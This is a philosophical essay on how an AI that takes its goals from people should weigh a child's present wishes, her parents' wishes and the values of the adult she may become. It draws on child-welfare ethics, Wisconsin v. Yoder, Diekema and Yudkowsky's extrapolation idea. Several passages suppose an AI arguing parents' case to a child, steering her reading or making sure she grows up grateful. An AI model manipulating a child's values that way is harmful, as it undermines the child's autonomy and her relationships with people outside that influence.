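An AI that tries to satisfy a child's present wishes seems to assume that satisfying them makes her life go well. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, describes the general form of this view, that what is good for us in itself is getting what we want. Most of its supporters think that satisfying a stronger desire does more good, but they disagree about whether the desire's duration matters.

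The view that only the strength of a wish matters looks odd when applied to small children. A four-year-old may want an ice cream more intensely than her father has wanted anything all week, and forget about it in ten minutes. On this view, the AI should put the ice cream first. Skelton observes in *Children and Well-Being* that what children want often doesn't match their best interests, partly because they reason less well than adults.

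A supporter of the desire view can reply that only informed desires count, much as in Yudkowsky's extrapolation. This works for boiling water, but if Ana knew everything an adult knows, she might no longer want to build dens or play pirates. Correcting her wishes this way could remove the ones that make sense only for a child.

Anthony Skelton prefers a mixed view, on which a child does well when she is happy and her happiness comes from things worth being happy about, such as play, learning and friendship. Both conditions are necessary, so on this view a child who loves tormenting the cat isn't doing well, and neither is one who gets an excellent education but takes no joy in it. But in *Tiny happy people faring well*, Skelton (2015) also says that these goods will have to change as a child develops, perhaps a great deal, and that it remains to be seen whether his view can handle this. An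 AI helping a nine-year-old would therefore need to know what is good for a child of that age.

Childhood may also have goods of its own. In *Unfinished Adults and Defective Children*, Gheaus (2015) describes a tradition, dating back to Aristotle, that sees children as imperfect because they are unfinished adults, and counts Schapiro as a recent member. Gheaus, Colin Macleod and Samantha Brennan argue instead that a good childhood is valuable in itself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, two childhoods could prepare people equally well for adult life, and one could be better because it had more play, more free time and less responsibility.

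A thought experiment from Brighouse supports them. In it, happy children tend to become unhappy adults, so the surest way to raise a flourishing adult is to make childhood dreary. Allowing a child some fun in that world, knowing that she would be worse off as an adult, seems at least as reasonable as making her childhood as dreary as possible.

Adult values could easily undercount these goods. The philosopher Michael Slote compares childhood successes to dreams, which people discount unless they affect waking life. A grown-up Ana who plays in an orchestra may likewise discount the afternoons she spent practising, because she hardly remembers them and likes her job. Her parents may also care more about the musician than about the afternoons, but nine-year-old Ana has to live through them. Even if her wish has no authority, it is evidence about her childhood that the other sources are likely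 to miss.

Some philosophers think that childhood has bad features too. Sarah Hannan, for instance, suggests that children are badly off because they are so vulnerable to their parents and have no settled identity. If that's right, a child's complaint about being bossed around could be evidence of real harm as well as immaturity.

### How would an AI find out what a child wants?

Ana says she wants to stop playing the violin, but suppose she also plays film tunes in her bedroom when she thinks nobody is listening. Her words and behaviour then conflict, as they did for Baum's fast-driving environmentalist, but an adult can usually explain the mismatch. Ana may hate only the exam pieces, or the teacher, and not have realised it. The AI would do better to ask her why she wants to stop than to keep weighing the evidence for and against the violin.

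Asking children what they want is also difficult. A child may give different answers on the same day to "Would you like your afternoons back?" and "Won't you be sad when your friends are in the orchestra?" Brighouse discusses a survey in one of the poorest parts of the United Kingdom, in which children aged seven to fourteen ranked measures that might improve their lives. The researchers took the measures from an earlier survey of children, so adults hadn't simply supplied them. Safe, clean parks came near the top, along with stopping vicious dogs and school bullies. More teachers and smaller classes came last, and poverty wasn't on the list. One of the researchers said that these children, when asked who is poor, say "not us".

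The children's answers were useful evidence about dogs and bullies, but poor evidence about the causes of their problems. Brighouse notes that leading questions could probably have got the children to say they wanted more money, but would have shaped their answers instead of discovering them. An AI that tells a child more about her situation to learn what she would then want runs the same risk. She may have few opinions of her own with which to resist what it suggests.

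Children also say things to please adults, or repeat what they have heard at home. Brighouse thinks that when young children express a religious commitment, they are almost always reflecting the views of their parents or some other authority. If an AI gave authority to a six-year-old's religious views, it would in practice give her parents' views extra weight, much as letting them cast a vote for her would.

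Mullin's account complicates this, because she thinks that children's love for their parents can be a source of autonomy. Ana might keep playing because she loves her father and enjoys making him happy, which would be her own reason. Or she might keep playing because she dreads his disappointment. Either way, she could tell the AI "I want to carry on". The AI would learn more by seeing whether she still wants to play after her father has convinced her that he doesn't mind if she stops. It would also have to consider that Ana may want to please the AI.

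Another problem is that children change their minds. It helps to know how often adults do the same before treating this as a sign that a child has no real will. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) showed adults pairs of imaginary kidney patients and asked which patient should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, including their number of dependent children, the years of life they would gain and their past violent crimes. Each session had 60 pairs, and participants could take part in as many as five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that participants wouldn't recognise them.

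Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. On average, they changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. They were less consistent when they found the choice hard and when they took more of the patients' features into account. Slower answers were also slightly less consistent, so the changes weren't simply due to carelessness.

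Keswani and colleagues also trained a simple statistical model on each person's choices in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less closely the models matched, although the effect was small. About 150 people were relatively unstable in both their repeated answers and their models. When the researchers trained AI models to predict individual people's choices, the error rate was up to 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the most stable group. Predictions for the unstable group also tended to get worse over time.

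The choices alone couldn't show why people changed. Some participants came to rely on fewer features over time, which could mean that they had worked out what mattered to them or that they were tired. An AI should follow the change in the first case and probably ignore it in the second. A child like Ana may also change because she is growing up or experimenting. PLATO's *What is a child*, a summary of Schapiro's 1999 paper, describes her idea that children "try on" selves through play as they learn to speak in their own voices. A girl who is a violinist in March and a footballer in May may be doing this. If so, her wish in May is real but not final.

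The comparison with adults has limits. The participants were judging strangers' medical needs, not choosing how to spend their own afternoons, and two weeks is very short compared with a childhood. Most people who started the study didn't finish enough sessions to be counted, and those who dropped out may have been less consistent. Still, if attentive adults can reverse up to a fifth of their answers within two weeks, a child changing her mind once or twice is weak evidence that she doesn't know what she wants.

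Asking more than once helps when a child's answers waver at random. Suppose Ana's answer matches her real view 85 per cent of the time, and each answer is independent. If the AI asks three times and takes the majority answer, it will be right about 94 per cent of the time. But if she says what she thinks her father wants to hear, she will probably say it all three times, and the AI will become more confident in the wrong answer. She may also take the repeated question as a hint that her first answer was wrong. The AI would probably learn more by letting her stop lessons for a term than by asking again, though she might lose her place with the teacher.

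## When can parents' wishes stand in for the child's?

Ana's parents may want her to keep playing the violin for her own good or because of their own hopes. Her father, for example, gave up the cello as a boy and would love to have a musician in the family.

If the AI doesn't separate what the parents think is good for Ana from what they hope for, it will count their hopes twice, once as the parents' preferences and once as Ana's.

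Suppose the designers give the parents' own hopes a fifth of the weight in decisions about Ana, and her good the other four fifths. The AI estimates her good by giving equal weight to what Ana says and what her parents think is best for her. Ana wants to stop playing the violin, and her parents hope she will continue. If they put their hopes aside, they would call the question a toss-up, so their judgement would be split evenly and Ana would get to stop by 60 per cent to 40. But if their hopes lead them to tell the AI that continuing is best for her, continuing wins by the same margin. Their hopes then have 60 per cent of the weight in the decision, instead of the 20 per cent the designers intended.

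The AI couldn't tell from the parents' behaviour alone whether they drive Ana to her lessons every Tuesday because they think music is good for her or because they want a violinist. It would learn more by checking whether their opinion changes with the facts. If Ana's teacher reports that she cries before lessons and her parents' view doesn't change at all, that view is probably mostly hope. The AI could also ask what they would advise for a neighbour's daughter with the same talent and the same complaints.

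These tests work less well on deep convictions. Swift (2020) points out in *Parents' Rights, Children's Religion* that a mother who believes her child faces eternal damnation can't set that belief aside when she thinks about the child's good. Swift describes four kinds of religious parent who all go too far, some much further than others. The first sees the child only as a way to increase the number of believers. The second loves the child but doesn't care whether he can decide for himself. The third does care, but has such strong convictions that ordinary family life makes it hard for the child to disagree. The fourth makes sure the child can decide, but sometimes steers him towards the faith out of love.

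All four parents might tell an AI to bring the boy up in their religion. The parent who wants more believers is telling the AI nothing about what is good for the boy, so the AI shouldn't count that wish on his behalf. The other three are sincerely judging what is good for him, and the AI can't dismiss their judgement as a mere preference just because it doubts their theology.

### Why do parents get to decide?

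American law normally leaves a child's medical treatment to the parents, and Diekema (2004), in *Parental Refusals of Medical Treatment*, gives four reasons for this. Most parents care about their children and know them better than outsiders do. Parents are also well placed to weigh one family member's needs against another's. They should be free to raise children by their own standards and pass those standards on. Finally, families need some freedom from intrusion to flourish.

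Only parents' care for Ana and knowledge of her make their views good evidence of what she needs, and that evidence has limits. They may know exactly how she behaves when she is tired but not whether she could earn a living as a musician. And if parents' authority rested on knowledge alone, an AI that knew Ana better could take over that authority.

In *Family Values*, Brighouse and Swift argue that children need a close relationship with particular adults who both love them and have authority over them. This reason for letting parents decide doesn't depend on their being the best judges. In Swift's later account, children learn self-control and empathy by identifying with such adults. Someone who consulted an official manual before choosing supper or a bedtime story wouldn't provide this relationship, so parents need room to use their own judgement and be themselves. Adults benefit from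 the relationship too. Swift thinks that even if robots could raise children slightly better than people can, we could reasonably refuse to hand the job over, because being a parent adds so much to so many lives.

This argument also limits what parents may do. As parents, they have only the rights they need for that relationship. Swift describes them as fiduciaries, people who hold power over someone in order to serve that person's interests. He allows parents lives of their own, so Ana's father may take her to concerts, play his records at home and choose a holiday near a music festival. He may insist on lessons because he has noticed her talent, but not because he wants to have produced a musician.

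Some philosophers give more weight to parents' hopes. Hohl (2025), in *Is It Morally Permissible for Parents to Attempt to Convince Their Children*, discusses Colin Macleod's view that passing on one's own idea of a good life is part of what makes parenting valuable. Macleod would let parents favour that idea provisionally, as long as they don't shield the child from other influences or from criticism of their view. If he is right, an AI should give the father's hope some weight but still treat it as the father's, not Ana's.

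### May parents pass on their own values?

Matthew Clayton, who is stricter than Swift, argues in *Anti-Perfectionist Childrearing* (2013) that parents act illegitimately if they enrol a child in controversial religious practices. His objection covers all "comprehensive views", meaning outlooks on how to live that reasonable people disagree about, so it applies to veganism as well as Catholicism. Hohl explains that Clayton compares a young child to a patient in a coma. A surgeon who thinks the patient would look better with a different nose should wait for the patient to wake up and agree. Parents should likewise wait until the child can judge for herself, because otherwise she can complain as an adult that they chose her ends without her consent.

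Clayton cares mainly about the parents' reasons. One parent might serve meat to provide a balanced diet, and another to bring up a committed meat-eater. The dinners are identical, but only the second parent fails to respect the child's independence. Outsiders usually can't tell which reason a parent has, and Hohl thinks it would be too intrusive for a government to try. An AI that reads parents' preferences might be able to tell. If it followed Clayton's rule, it would help with the balanced diet and ignore the wish to raise a meat-eater.

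Hohl objects that children aren't asleep. They start asking "why" at two or three, and some ask about the nature of God at four or five, so they help form their own values. Parents may therefore try to convince a child of what they believe, but they may not try to control whether she believes it. They have to encourage questions, tell the truth and respect other views, and they can't punish disagreement or make the child act as if she agrees. They must also make sure she spends time with adults who influence her and whom they don't control. For example, an atheist mother should let a Christian neighbour make the case for Christianity, and may then argue back.

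Hohl seems right about nine-year-olds, who can and often do argue with their parents. The coma comparison better fits a toddler who learns to say grace before she knows what it means, and Hohl agrees that this kind of conditioning is wrong.

### Three standards for overruling parents

Doctors and courts have had to decide when a parent's choice is bad enough to set aside. Diekema compares three standards.

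If an adult falls into a coma, her family can go by what she used to say about medical treatment. Substituted judgement extends this idea to people who have never been able to decide, with others working out what they would want if they could. Diekema argues that it can't reasonably apply to young children, because they have no earlier settled values to consult. An AI that extrapolates a baby's wishes has the same problem. If it takes the missing values from the parents, it will present the parents' hopes as the baby's. The objection is much weaker for a fifteen-year-old, who has values of her own.

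The best-interests standard is to choose the option that would do the child the most good. Diekema thinks parents neither can nor should always meet it. He drives his own children to Starbucks for his morning coffee, which exposes them to a small risk for his benefit, and few people would call this wrong. The standard also doesn't specify whose idea of the good to use. Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse a blood transfusion for their child may sincerely believe they are acting in the child's best interests, since they think salvation is at stake.

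Diekema therefore proposes a harm threshold, under which the state should overrule parents only if their decision puts the child at significant risk of serious harm compared with the alternatives. The harm must be imminent, the treatment must be necessary and known to work, its benefits must clearly outweigh its burdens, and no less intrusive option can be enough. The state must also treat similar cases alike, and most parents should be able to agree that it acted reasonably.

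The transfusion meets these conditions easily. The case of Colin Newmark, a boy with lymphoma whose parents were Christian Scientists, was much less clear. Chemotherapy gave him less than a 40 per cent chance of survival, and he would die without it. The Delaware Supreme Court respected his parents' refusal because the treatment was toxic and likely to fail. Diekema also thinks that in a well-vaccinated community, a parent's refusal of a vaccine rarely meets the threshold for overriding it, though it might if the child had a deep, dirty wound and no protection against tetanus.

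Applying the harm threshold can still involve disputes about values, because parents who think a transfusion would deny their child salvation see the transfusion, rather than its refusal, as the serious harm. Diekema says that the state should look at the likely outcome and ignore the parents' reasons. This makes sense for a judge who only has to allow or forbid a decision. But an AI that takes its goals from people also has to decide whose wish it is counting, and it needs to know the parents' reasons to do that.

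*When Parents and Providers Disagree* adds that people deciding for a child should use a different standard from the one for state interference. An AI could follow this by using best interests when it gives advice and the harm threshold when it considers going against the parents. Unlike a court, it could also leave a decision alone but refuse to help with it. If Ana's parents ask the AI to nag her about practising, it can decline without stopping them from doing so themselves. That option matters because the harm threshold is a poor guide to slow influences on a child's values, such as ten years of one-sided teaching, which may do a lot of harm even if no single day is an emergency.

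### *Wisconsin v. Yoder*

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) concerned three fathers from Amish communities, which keep apart from modern society for religious reasons. Wisconsin required children to attend school until sixteen, but the fathers refused to send theirs, aged fourteen and fifteen, after the eighth grade, and a county court fined them five dollars each. The fathers believed that high school would endanger their own salvation as well as their children's, so they had a personal stake in the decision in addition to a view about what was good for the children.

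The Supreme Court ruled for the fathers. The majority found that the Amish trained their children well for life in their own community, and that missing one or two years of school wouldn't damage the children's health or leave them unable to support themselves. This reasoning is close to a harm threshold. The majority also said the case depended on the parents' religious freedom, not the children's, because Wisconsin had prosecuted the parents. It left open what should happen if a child wanted to attend high school and the parents refused.

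Justice William Douglas dissented in part. He argued that exempting the parents would inevitably impose their religious ideas on the children, so a child mature enough to disagree should be heard first. Such a child might want to be a pianist, an astronaut or an oceanographer. Frieda Yoder, who was fifteen, had testified that her religion was her only reason for leaving school, so Douglas agreed with the ruling for her father. He dissented about the other two fathers because nobody had asked their children, Vernon Yutzy and Barbara Miller, for their views. He thought asking children was practical, since a 1968 survey had counted only 256 school-age Amish children in the state.

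The majority replied that the record showed no conflict between the children and their parents. That is weak evidence that they agreed, because two of the three children never testified. Douglas cited one Amish church in Pennsylvania that had lost 30 per cent of its members, and reports of losses up to 50 per cent elsewhere. If those figures were typical, Amish parents who spoke for their children about religion would have been wrong about a large minority of them.

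Hearing the children wouldn't have solved everything. Frieda's faith came from her family and community, and she was testifying at her father's trial. She could have been sincere and still repeating his view. An AI that counted her testimony and then added her father's opinion of what was good for her might be counting one source twice. But it can't find out whether she disagrees without asking her.

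The majority also argued that if Wisconsin forced the children to attend school for two more years, it would itself influence their religious future. Exempting the parents would influence it too. Likewise, an AI that can affect a child's upbringing doesn't become neutral by ignoring the parents.

### What changes when an AI carries out the parents' wishes?

Courts can leave parents a lot of discretion partly because parents can't do everything they would like to. They get tired, contradict each other and go out to work, and their children talk to friends and read in secret. The Amish fathers could keep their children out of high school, but they couldn't answer every doubt with the most persuasive reply available. A capable AI could do that for them. It could also choose which books a child comes across, and detect that she was losing her faith before she had told anyone. A parental right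 that does limited harm when parents act alone could do much more harm with an AI's help.

Swift's argument gives parents little claim to such help. He accepts that they will influence their children's beliefs, because a parent who constantly hid what she thought would become distant. But Ana doesn't get to know her father any better when a program argues his case for him. Hohl's conditions also count against such help. An AI that follows the parents' instructions is under their control, and if Ana spends her evenings talking to it, she has less time for people outside their control.

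Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, imagines an extreme case in *Against the “Value Alignment” of Future Artificial Intelligence*, an essay published by Ethical Systems. Some parents might like a button they could press in their child's infancy to guarantee that the child would keep their religion, politics and way of life. He thinks pressing it would grossly violate the child's autonomy. He also thinks children's values are often better than their parents', because each generation can keep its elders' insights and correct some of their mistakes. He argues that people should give superintelligent AI similar freedom to form its own values, but his point about children doesn't depend on that conclusion. An AI that did whatever parents asked could have a similar effect to the button.

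The claim about progress is easy to doubt, since children can also turn out crueller than their parents. Schwitzgebel expects only a slow upward trend, and only when nothing counteracts it. His point about autonomy doesn't depend on progress, because a child could have a right to form her own values even if they ended up slightly worse.

Parents might also reply that somebody will shape their child's values whatever the parents do. The philosopher Tim Fowler, whom Hohl discusses, worries that if parents hold back, children may fall for consumer culture instead. This is a good reason for parents to speak up for their values, but not to let them guarantee that the child adopts those values. Parents who think that following the true path matters more than choosing it freely will reject the whole argument, and Swift admits that his disagreement with them is fundamental.

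Schwitzgebel's comparison between children and AI is weaker. Children start out with ordinary human feelings and very little power, so people can usually survive their rebellions, whereas a superintelligence might have a great deal of power and no human feelings. Joe Carlsmith, in an essay series on control and AI, also points out that people's values include tolerance of values unlike theirs. An AI that took its goals from humanity might therefore protect children's freedom, but one that consulted a single couple would do so only if the couple valued it.

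Parental controls on current chatbots mostly let parents decide what is safe for their children. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced controls for ChatGPT. Parents who linked their account to a teenager's could set hours when ChatGPT was unavailable, turn off voice, memory and image generation, and keep the teenager's chats out of model training. Linked accounts also had stricter limits on content. Parents couldn't read the chats, but OpenAI could alert them to signs of serious danger, such as self-harm. In October 2025 Meta announced controls that would let parents block one-to-one chats with its AI characters and see which topics their teenagers were discussing. Neither company offered a setting that would make the chatbot argue for the parents' religion or the career they want for their child, and it would be wise not to add one.

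### Parents who disagree, are absent or do harm

Suppose Ana's mother decides Ana should stop, while her father still wants her to continue. Neither choice would do serious harm, so the harm threshold doesn't settle the disagreement. Courts that settle disputes between separated parents usually ask what is best for the child, and English courts also have to consider the child's own wishes in the light of her age and understanding. An AI could do much the same. If the parents' judgements carry equal weight, Ana's wish is probably the best evidence left, and it should normally decide the matter. The AI shouldn't simply obey whichever parent set up the account.

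When parents disagree about beliefs, the AI often doesn't need to decide who is right and can just explain each parent's view. As Hohl notes, some children already hear very different views from their two parents, and having to think about both can help them develop their own.

Some children have no parent to ask. Brighouse and Swift think the relationships that matter have little to do with biology, so a grandmother who is raising a child has a much better claim to speak for him than a father who left before he was born. A child in an institution may have nobody who knows her well, and the AI may then know more about her than any adult does. If Brighouse and Swift are right, it still shouldn't stand in for her parents, because she needs someone who loves her as well as understands her, and an accurate model provides only the understanding. The AI would do better to help find her such a person,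 and to rely more on what she says in the meantime.

Parents who abuse a child lose their claim to speak for the child, because their authority existed to serve the child's interests. They may still know useful facts, such as the child's allergies, and the AI can use these without giving the parents' wishes any weight. It is harder to tell which parents have lost this claim. The Canadian Paediatric Society's *Medical neglect* lists parents who choose an unproven treatment over an effective one, but also clinicians who haven't considered all the options or don't understand what is influencing the family. An AI could make the same mistakes as these clinicians in thousands of families at once.

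An AI could also trust the wrong parent. Alerting parents that a teenager is in distress usually brings in the people best able to help. But if a teenager is in distress because his father hits him, the father learns from the alert that his son has been talking to someone about it. An AI that sends such alerts needs another adult it can send them to.

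## Can an AI use the values of the adult the child will become?

If Ana's parents can't always speak for her, perhaps the woman she will become can. That woman will have an adult's judgement, and because she is Ana, nobody could accuse the AI of putting someone else's wishes first. But she doesn't exist yet, so the AI would have to work out her values. It could do this in two ways, which are easy to confuse.

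The AI could idealise nine-year-old Ana by taking her mind as it is now and working out what she would want if she knew more and thought for longer. Or it could predict how she will change as she grows up and what she will care about at 29. The prediction requires the AI to assume an upbringing for Ana, whereas it can idealise her using only what she is like now.

Yudkowsky counts both a year of thinking and fifty years of growing up as extrapolation, without distinguishing between them. For Ana, the fifty years include puberty, a first job and perhaps children of her own. These experiences will change what she cares about, whether or not they give her better reasons.

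### Why a wiser child isn't an adult

A simulated child could know what he will want later without wanting it. Suppose a seven-year-old boy thinks kissing is disgusting. An AI could teach a simulation of him everything about adolescence, including that he will enjoy kissing, and give the simulated boy a century to think. He might well conclude that teenagers are strange and that he would rather skip puberty. When the real boy changes his mind at fourteen, hormones will be a large part of the reason.

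One could reply that the boy doesn't really know about kissing until he knows what it's like to want to kiss someone. In that case the AI has to give its simulated boy that experience, which will change him. He would also need to know what it's like to be a father, to lose a friend and to be bored at work. The AI would then be bringing up a simulated child and would have to decide which experiences he has and in what order.

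A child's wish to grow up might give the AI another route to her adult values. CEV takes account of the kind of person someone wishes to be, and many small children badly want to be grown up. But a four-year-old may think of a grown-up as someone who drives a bus and never has to go to bed. If the AI made her more like that, she would know much more but still have a four-year-old's values. Some children don't want to grow up at all.

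Yudkowsky also requires the extrapolation to start from the person's current self. The AI has to work out what Ana would count as wiser, then what that slightly wiser Ana would count as wiser, and so on. It can't pick an impressive adult and treat that adult's values as what Ana really wants. Ordinary growing up doesn't require the child to approve of each change. At nine, Ana might be horrified by the idea of finding her grandmother embarrassing at fourteen, but it may happen anyway.

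### Why there are many adults to choose from

An AI that predicts Ana's future can account for the hormones, but it will find many adults she could become. She might be a violinist, a footballer, or someone whose teacher told her at eleven that she was good at chemistry.

Yudkowsky describes the same problem with a grown man. He imagines Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what Fred would want a superintelligence's code to look like. Fred would need years of lessons before he could answer. Those years could produce different versions of Fred with different answers, and today's Fred might not recognise any of them.

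In the essay, distance means how far an extrapolated wish lies from the person's present understanding. At a short distance, the person would readily agree once someone explained the wish. At a medium distance, the person would need long education and argument before the wish seemed obvious in retrospect. At a long distance, the person would find it incomprehensible. Ana at nine could probably follow an explanation of why she might miss the orchestra, but she would need longer to understand saving for a pension. Nobody can explain anything to a six-month-old, so every adult wish is at a long distance for a baby.

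According to Yudkowsky, a "do this" from people's future selves should weaken with distance much faster than a "don't do that". He imagines an 80 per cent chance that people's remote future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody today can understand. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes. This seems sensible in Ana's case. If the AI predicts that she may love music at thirty, it has a good reason to protect her hearing and a much weaker one to make her practise.

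### What Yudkowsky wrote about infants

The 2004 essay uses super-infants as part of its argument against giving each person their own extrapolated wish. Yudkowsky writes that if an AI extrapolated infants, people with brain damage or people with Alzheimer's disease only as individuals, it might find that they lacked "the moral and social complexity to want to be rescued". By rescue he means what the other 95 per cent of humanity would call rescue. A too-literal individualism could then "wrench infants off their course to becoming humans", though he also thinks this course is not part of a six-month-old's own psychology.

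These sentences are hard to reconcile. If only what is in the baby's mind counts, the baby has no course of development to be diverted from. Yudkowsky can call the super-infant a disaster only if the genes and the parents also count for something. Combining everyone's wishes makes the parents' wishes count.

A baby's genes will guide its brain's development without help from the rest of humanity and regardless of what the baby wants. An AI that predicts the baby's future will therefore predict an ordinary human being, provided it assumes that somebody feeds and raises the child. It would get the super-infant only if it idealised the baby's mind and left out this development. So the passage is a good argument against idealising babies one at a time, but a weaker one against predicting their futures one at a time. Yudkowsky himself describes fifty years of growing up, which would seem to allow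 that kind of prediction.

Yudkowsky guesses that humanity might choose to define a range of acceptable starting minds and require any mind outside that range to grow into it. A six-year-old, for example, would have to grow into an eighteen-year-old "before deciding where to go from there". On the most natural reading, the child really grows up and then decides, so nobody needs to predict the adult's values. Elsewhere in the essay, he lists sending children to school among the practices that later generations might come to see as crimes.

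The case of infants shows that an AI needs something from outside the baby, but it doesn't show that the AI should extrapolate humanity collectively. Designers could meet that need without combining everyone's wishes. They could give each adult an individual wish, put guardians in charge of children, and add the rule about growing up to eighteen.

Yudkowsky would answer that somebody has to write those rules, and that an individual scheme would make them permanent. People who start with a collective process can later vote to give everyone their own wish, but he thinks people who start with separate wishes can't redesign the whole arrangement. This is his better argument, and it doesn't depend on anything about babies.

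The collective process also protects babies mainly by outvoting them. Fewer than two people in a hundred are under one year old, so even very strange extrapolated wishes from babies will hardly affect the result. That should be enough to prevent super-infants. But the result reflects what everyone else wants for babies, not what the babies would want as adults. When Yudkowsky imagines the AI letting infants go their own way, he pictures their parents weeping. Other people's wishes may be almost all there is to go on with a baby, but Ana at nine has plenty of her own, and the same process could outvote those too.

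It doesn't help that he puts infants together with people who have Alzheimer's, since those people once had values that their families may remember.

Yudkowsky has a reason to expect prediction to be easier for a population than for a person. An AI might be 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree to something without knowing how any particular person would answer. Similarly, it could probably predict that most of today's nine-year-olds will want good hospitals when they are fifty. That would help an AI that makes decisions for the whole world, but it wouldn't help Ana's family with the violin.

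### Would a three-year-old's wishes be safe to act on?

Two users of LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI, debated whom an AI's builders should consult in its 2011 *Stupid Questions Open Thread*. One thought that "every human" was a clear boundary and would attract the most cooperation. The other pointed out that two-year-olds are human, and that most voters would never accept giving them the vote.

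The first user then proposed simulating children's growth into adults before computing their CEV. People would presumably argue less about the age at which to stop the simulation than about whom to include. The other user asked what difference simulating their growth would make if CEV can already work out what someone would want with more knowledge and thought.

CEV's proposer answered that people acquire morality as they develop, and that three-year-olds have a more selfish morality than older people. A three-year-old who became "more the person he wished he was" would not necessarily be a moral adult. CEV also doesn't push people towards being more moral, since morality isn't a single quantity that an AI can increase.

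The sceptic replied by comparing three goals for a superintelligence: the current preferences of a typical three-year-old, those of a typical thirty-year-old, and a goal that is actually safe to carry out. The safe goal is enormously far from both the child's preferences and the adult's. Anyone who takes CEV seriously already assumes that it can cross the gap from the adult's preferences. To say that it couldn't cross the gap from the child's is like planning a teleporter from Boston to Denver while laughing at the idea of one that reaches San Francisco. The sceptic allowed that someone with a detailed theory of teleporters might know that they fail after two thousand miles, but nobody has such a theory of CEV.

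The problem may lie more in the beliefs the procedure has to work with than in the distance that the teleporter comparison emphasizes. Yudkowsky's Fred avoids becoming a murderer because he already believes that hatred never justifies killing. Without that belief, more knowledge and faster thinking would only make him better at murder. A three-year-old might want her new baby brother to go back to the hospital. If she learns that hospitals don't take babies back, she may look for another way to get rid of him.

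Young children already show some concern for others. In experiments, toddlers often help adults without any reward, and babies seem to prefer people who are kind to others. But young children also tend to favour their own group. An AI could build on this concern, but it is partial, and it isn't obvious that reflection would extend it to strangers.

The sceptic made a better point near the end of the exchange, arguing that a thirty-year-old who spent a year in a simulated world built on their own CEV would be far more likely to find it insane than roughly what they had in mind. The proposer was unsure. If the sceptic is right, a person's present decency is less of a guarantee of a good result than it seems. Either reflection leads nearly everyone to the same values, and a three-year-old is a perfectly good starting point, or the starting point matters a great deal, and choosing a thirty-year-old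 is a gamble too.

Simulating the child's growth first avoids that gamble but runs into the other problem, because the simulation needs an upbringing and the proposer doesn't specify one. The simulated child may also have to be a real person. Yudkowsky worries that an AI might not be able to model people well without simulating them in so much detail that the simulations are people themselves. He accepts that banning conscious simulations may make the predictions less accurate. If an AI ran a thousand detailed simulations of Ana's next twenty years, it might be raising a thousand real girls and giving some of them very bad upbringings.

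### Approval from someone who is no longer at risk

Growing up also changes what a person stands to lose. In 2010, users of the same forum argued about a fictional alien species whose adults eat most of their young and approve of the custom. A user called Clippy, who wrote in character as an AI devoted to paperclips, asked whether a young alien who wanted an exemption was a hypocrite, since it would want to eat children itself if it survived.

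The discussion turned to what follows if someone can predict, with 99.99 per cent accuracy, that the child will endorse the custom as an adult. One answer was that the adult knows it won't be eaten, and one might add that children who are eaten never grow up to give an opinion. The answer allows an extrapolation of the child's preferences to make the child cleverer and give it true information, but not to turn a child who might be eaten into an adult who is safe, because that change alone alters the preference. On this view, a child's preference counts if the child would still hold it after time to reflect and with extra intelligence that didn't come from ageing.

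Human examples are milder, but people who got through a harsh boarding school sometimes recommend it to others, and they don't have to go back. If Ana practices for an hour a day until she is eighteen, she will put in more than 3,000 hours. At thirty she will have the benefits, and the practice will be over. So the AI should ask whether nine-year-old Ana would agree if she understood the benefits as well as she will at thirty and still had the hours ahead of her, not just whether she would be glad afterward.

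This test gives sensible results for vaccination. A child who understood what tetanus does to people would probably accept the needle even though it would hurt. The test works less well for the violin because of the condition about ageing. Adults can usually put up with a dull hour for the sake of something ten years away, and that patience comes partly from having grown up. Without it, the Ana that the AI imagines is brilliant but can't sit still, and adding it starts to turn her into an adult.

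For a baby, the test has almost nothing to work with. In a later comment on the forum, another user argued that extrapolating a baby or an animal probably leaves most of the important details up to whoever does the extrapolating, or that the result may contain nothing adults would recognise as valuable. People would notice the second outcome, which is Yudkowsky's super-infant. The first is more insidious because the result could look fine. One company's AI might extrapolate a baby girl into a free-thinking scientist, and another's might extrapolate the same girl into a devoted mother of five. Each company could sincerely say it was following the baby's own wishes.

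Designers could check whether their own values influence the result by having several teams independently extrapolate the same baby's adult values. If the answers differ, the teams have supplied at least some of the content. Agreement would be less informative, since teams with similar educations might make the same assumptions.

### Consent that comes later

Parents often justify their decisions by appealing to the adults their children will become, as in "You'll thank me one day". In *Paternalism* (1972), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin described a parent's interference as a wager that the child will later recognise its wisdom. He called this "future-oriented consent", because it depends on what the child will come to welcome rather than what she welcomes now. Dworkin meant this as a limit on parents' power. They may overrule a child because she can't yet decide well, but only in ways they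 can expect her to accept eventually.

Using the future adult's values works well for brushing teeth. Ana hates it at four, but at thirty she will be glad that her parents insisted. If they hadn't, she would probably wish they had. Her approval is good evidence for insisting because it doesn't depend on which choice her parents made.

Her approval of the violin does depend on that, because each grown-up Ana will probably be glad of the choice that produced her. Dworkin's condition therefore permits both choices and gives no way to choose between them. It still works as a limit, because it rules out things like locking her in her room until she has learned a concerto, which neither woman is likely to be grateful for.

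A more serious objection is that an upbringing can produce the approval that is supposed to justify it. Suppose parents teach their daughter from infancy that a good woman obeys and doesn't ask questions. If they do it thoroughly, she will be grateful at thirty. Their wager will fail only if they do it badly and she resents them. So future-oriented consent seems to rule out indoctrination only when it is done badly. Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law, found a related circularity in the idea of raising a child for self-fulfilment.

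Human parents make this bet with little control over the result. An AI that talked to Ana every day for ten years could do far more to make sure she was grateful. Whether it would have any reason to depends on how its designers wrote its objective.

One way to detect approval that the choice itself produced is to also consult the adult who would result from the other choice. The diamond case was easy partly because Fred would end up preferring box B whichever box he opened. Likewise, the adult Ana would prefer to have brushed her teeth, whether or not she did. But a woman who grew up free to ask questions is unlikely to wish that her parents had trained her to obey, which suggests that only the training itself leads someone to approve of it.

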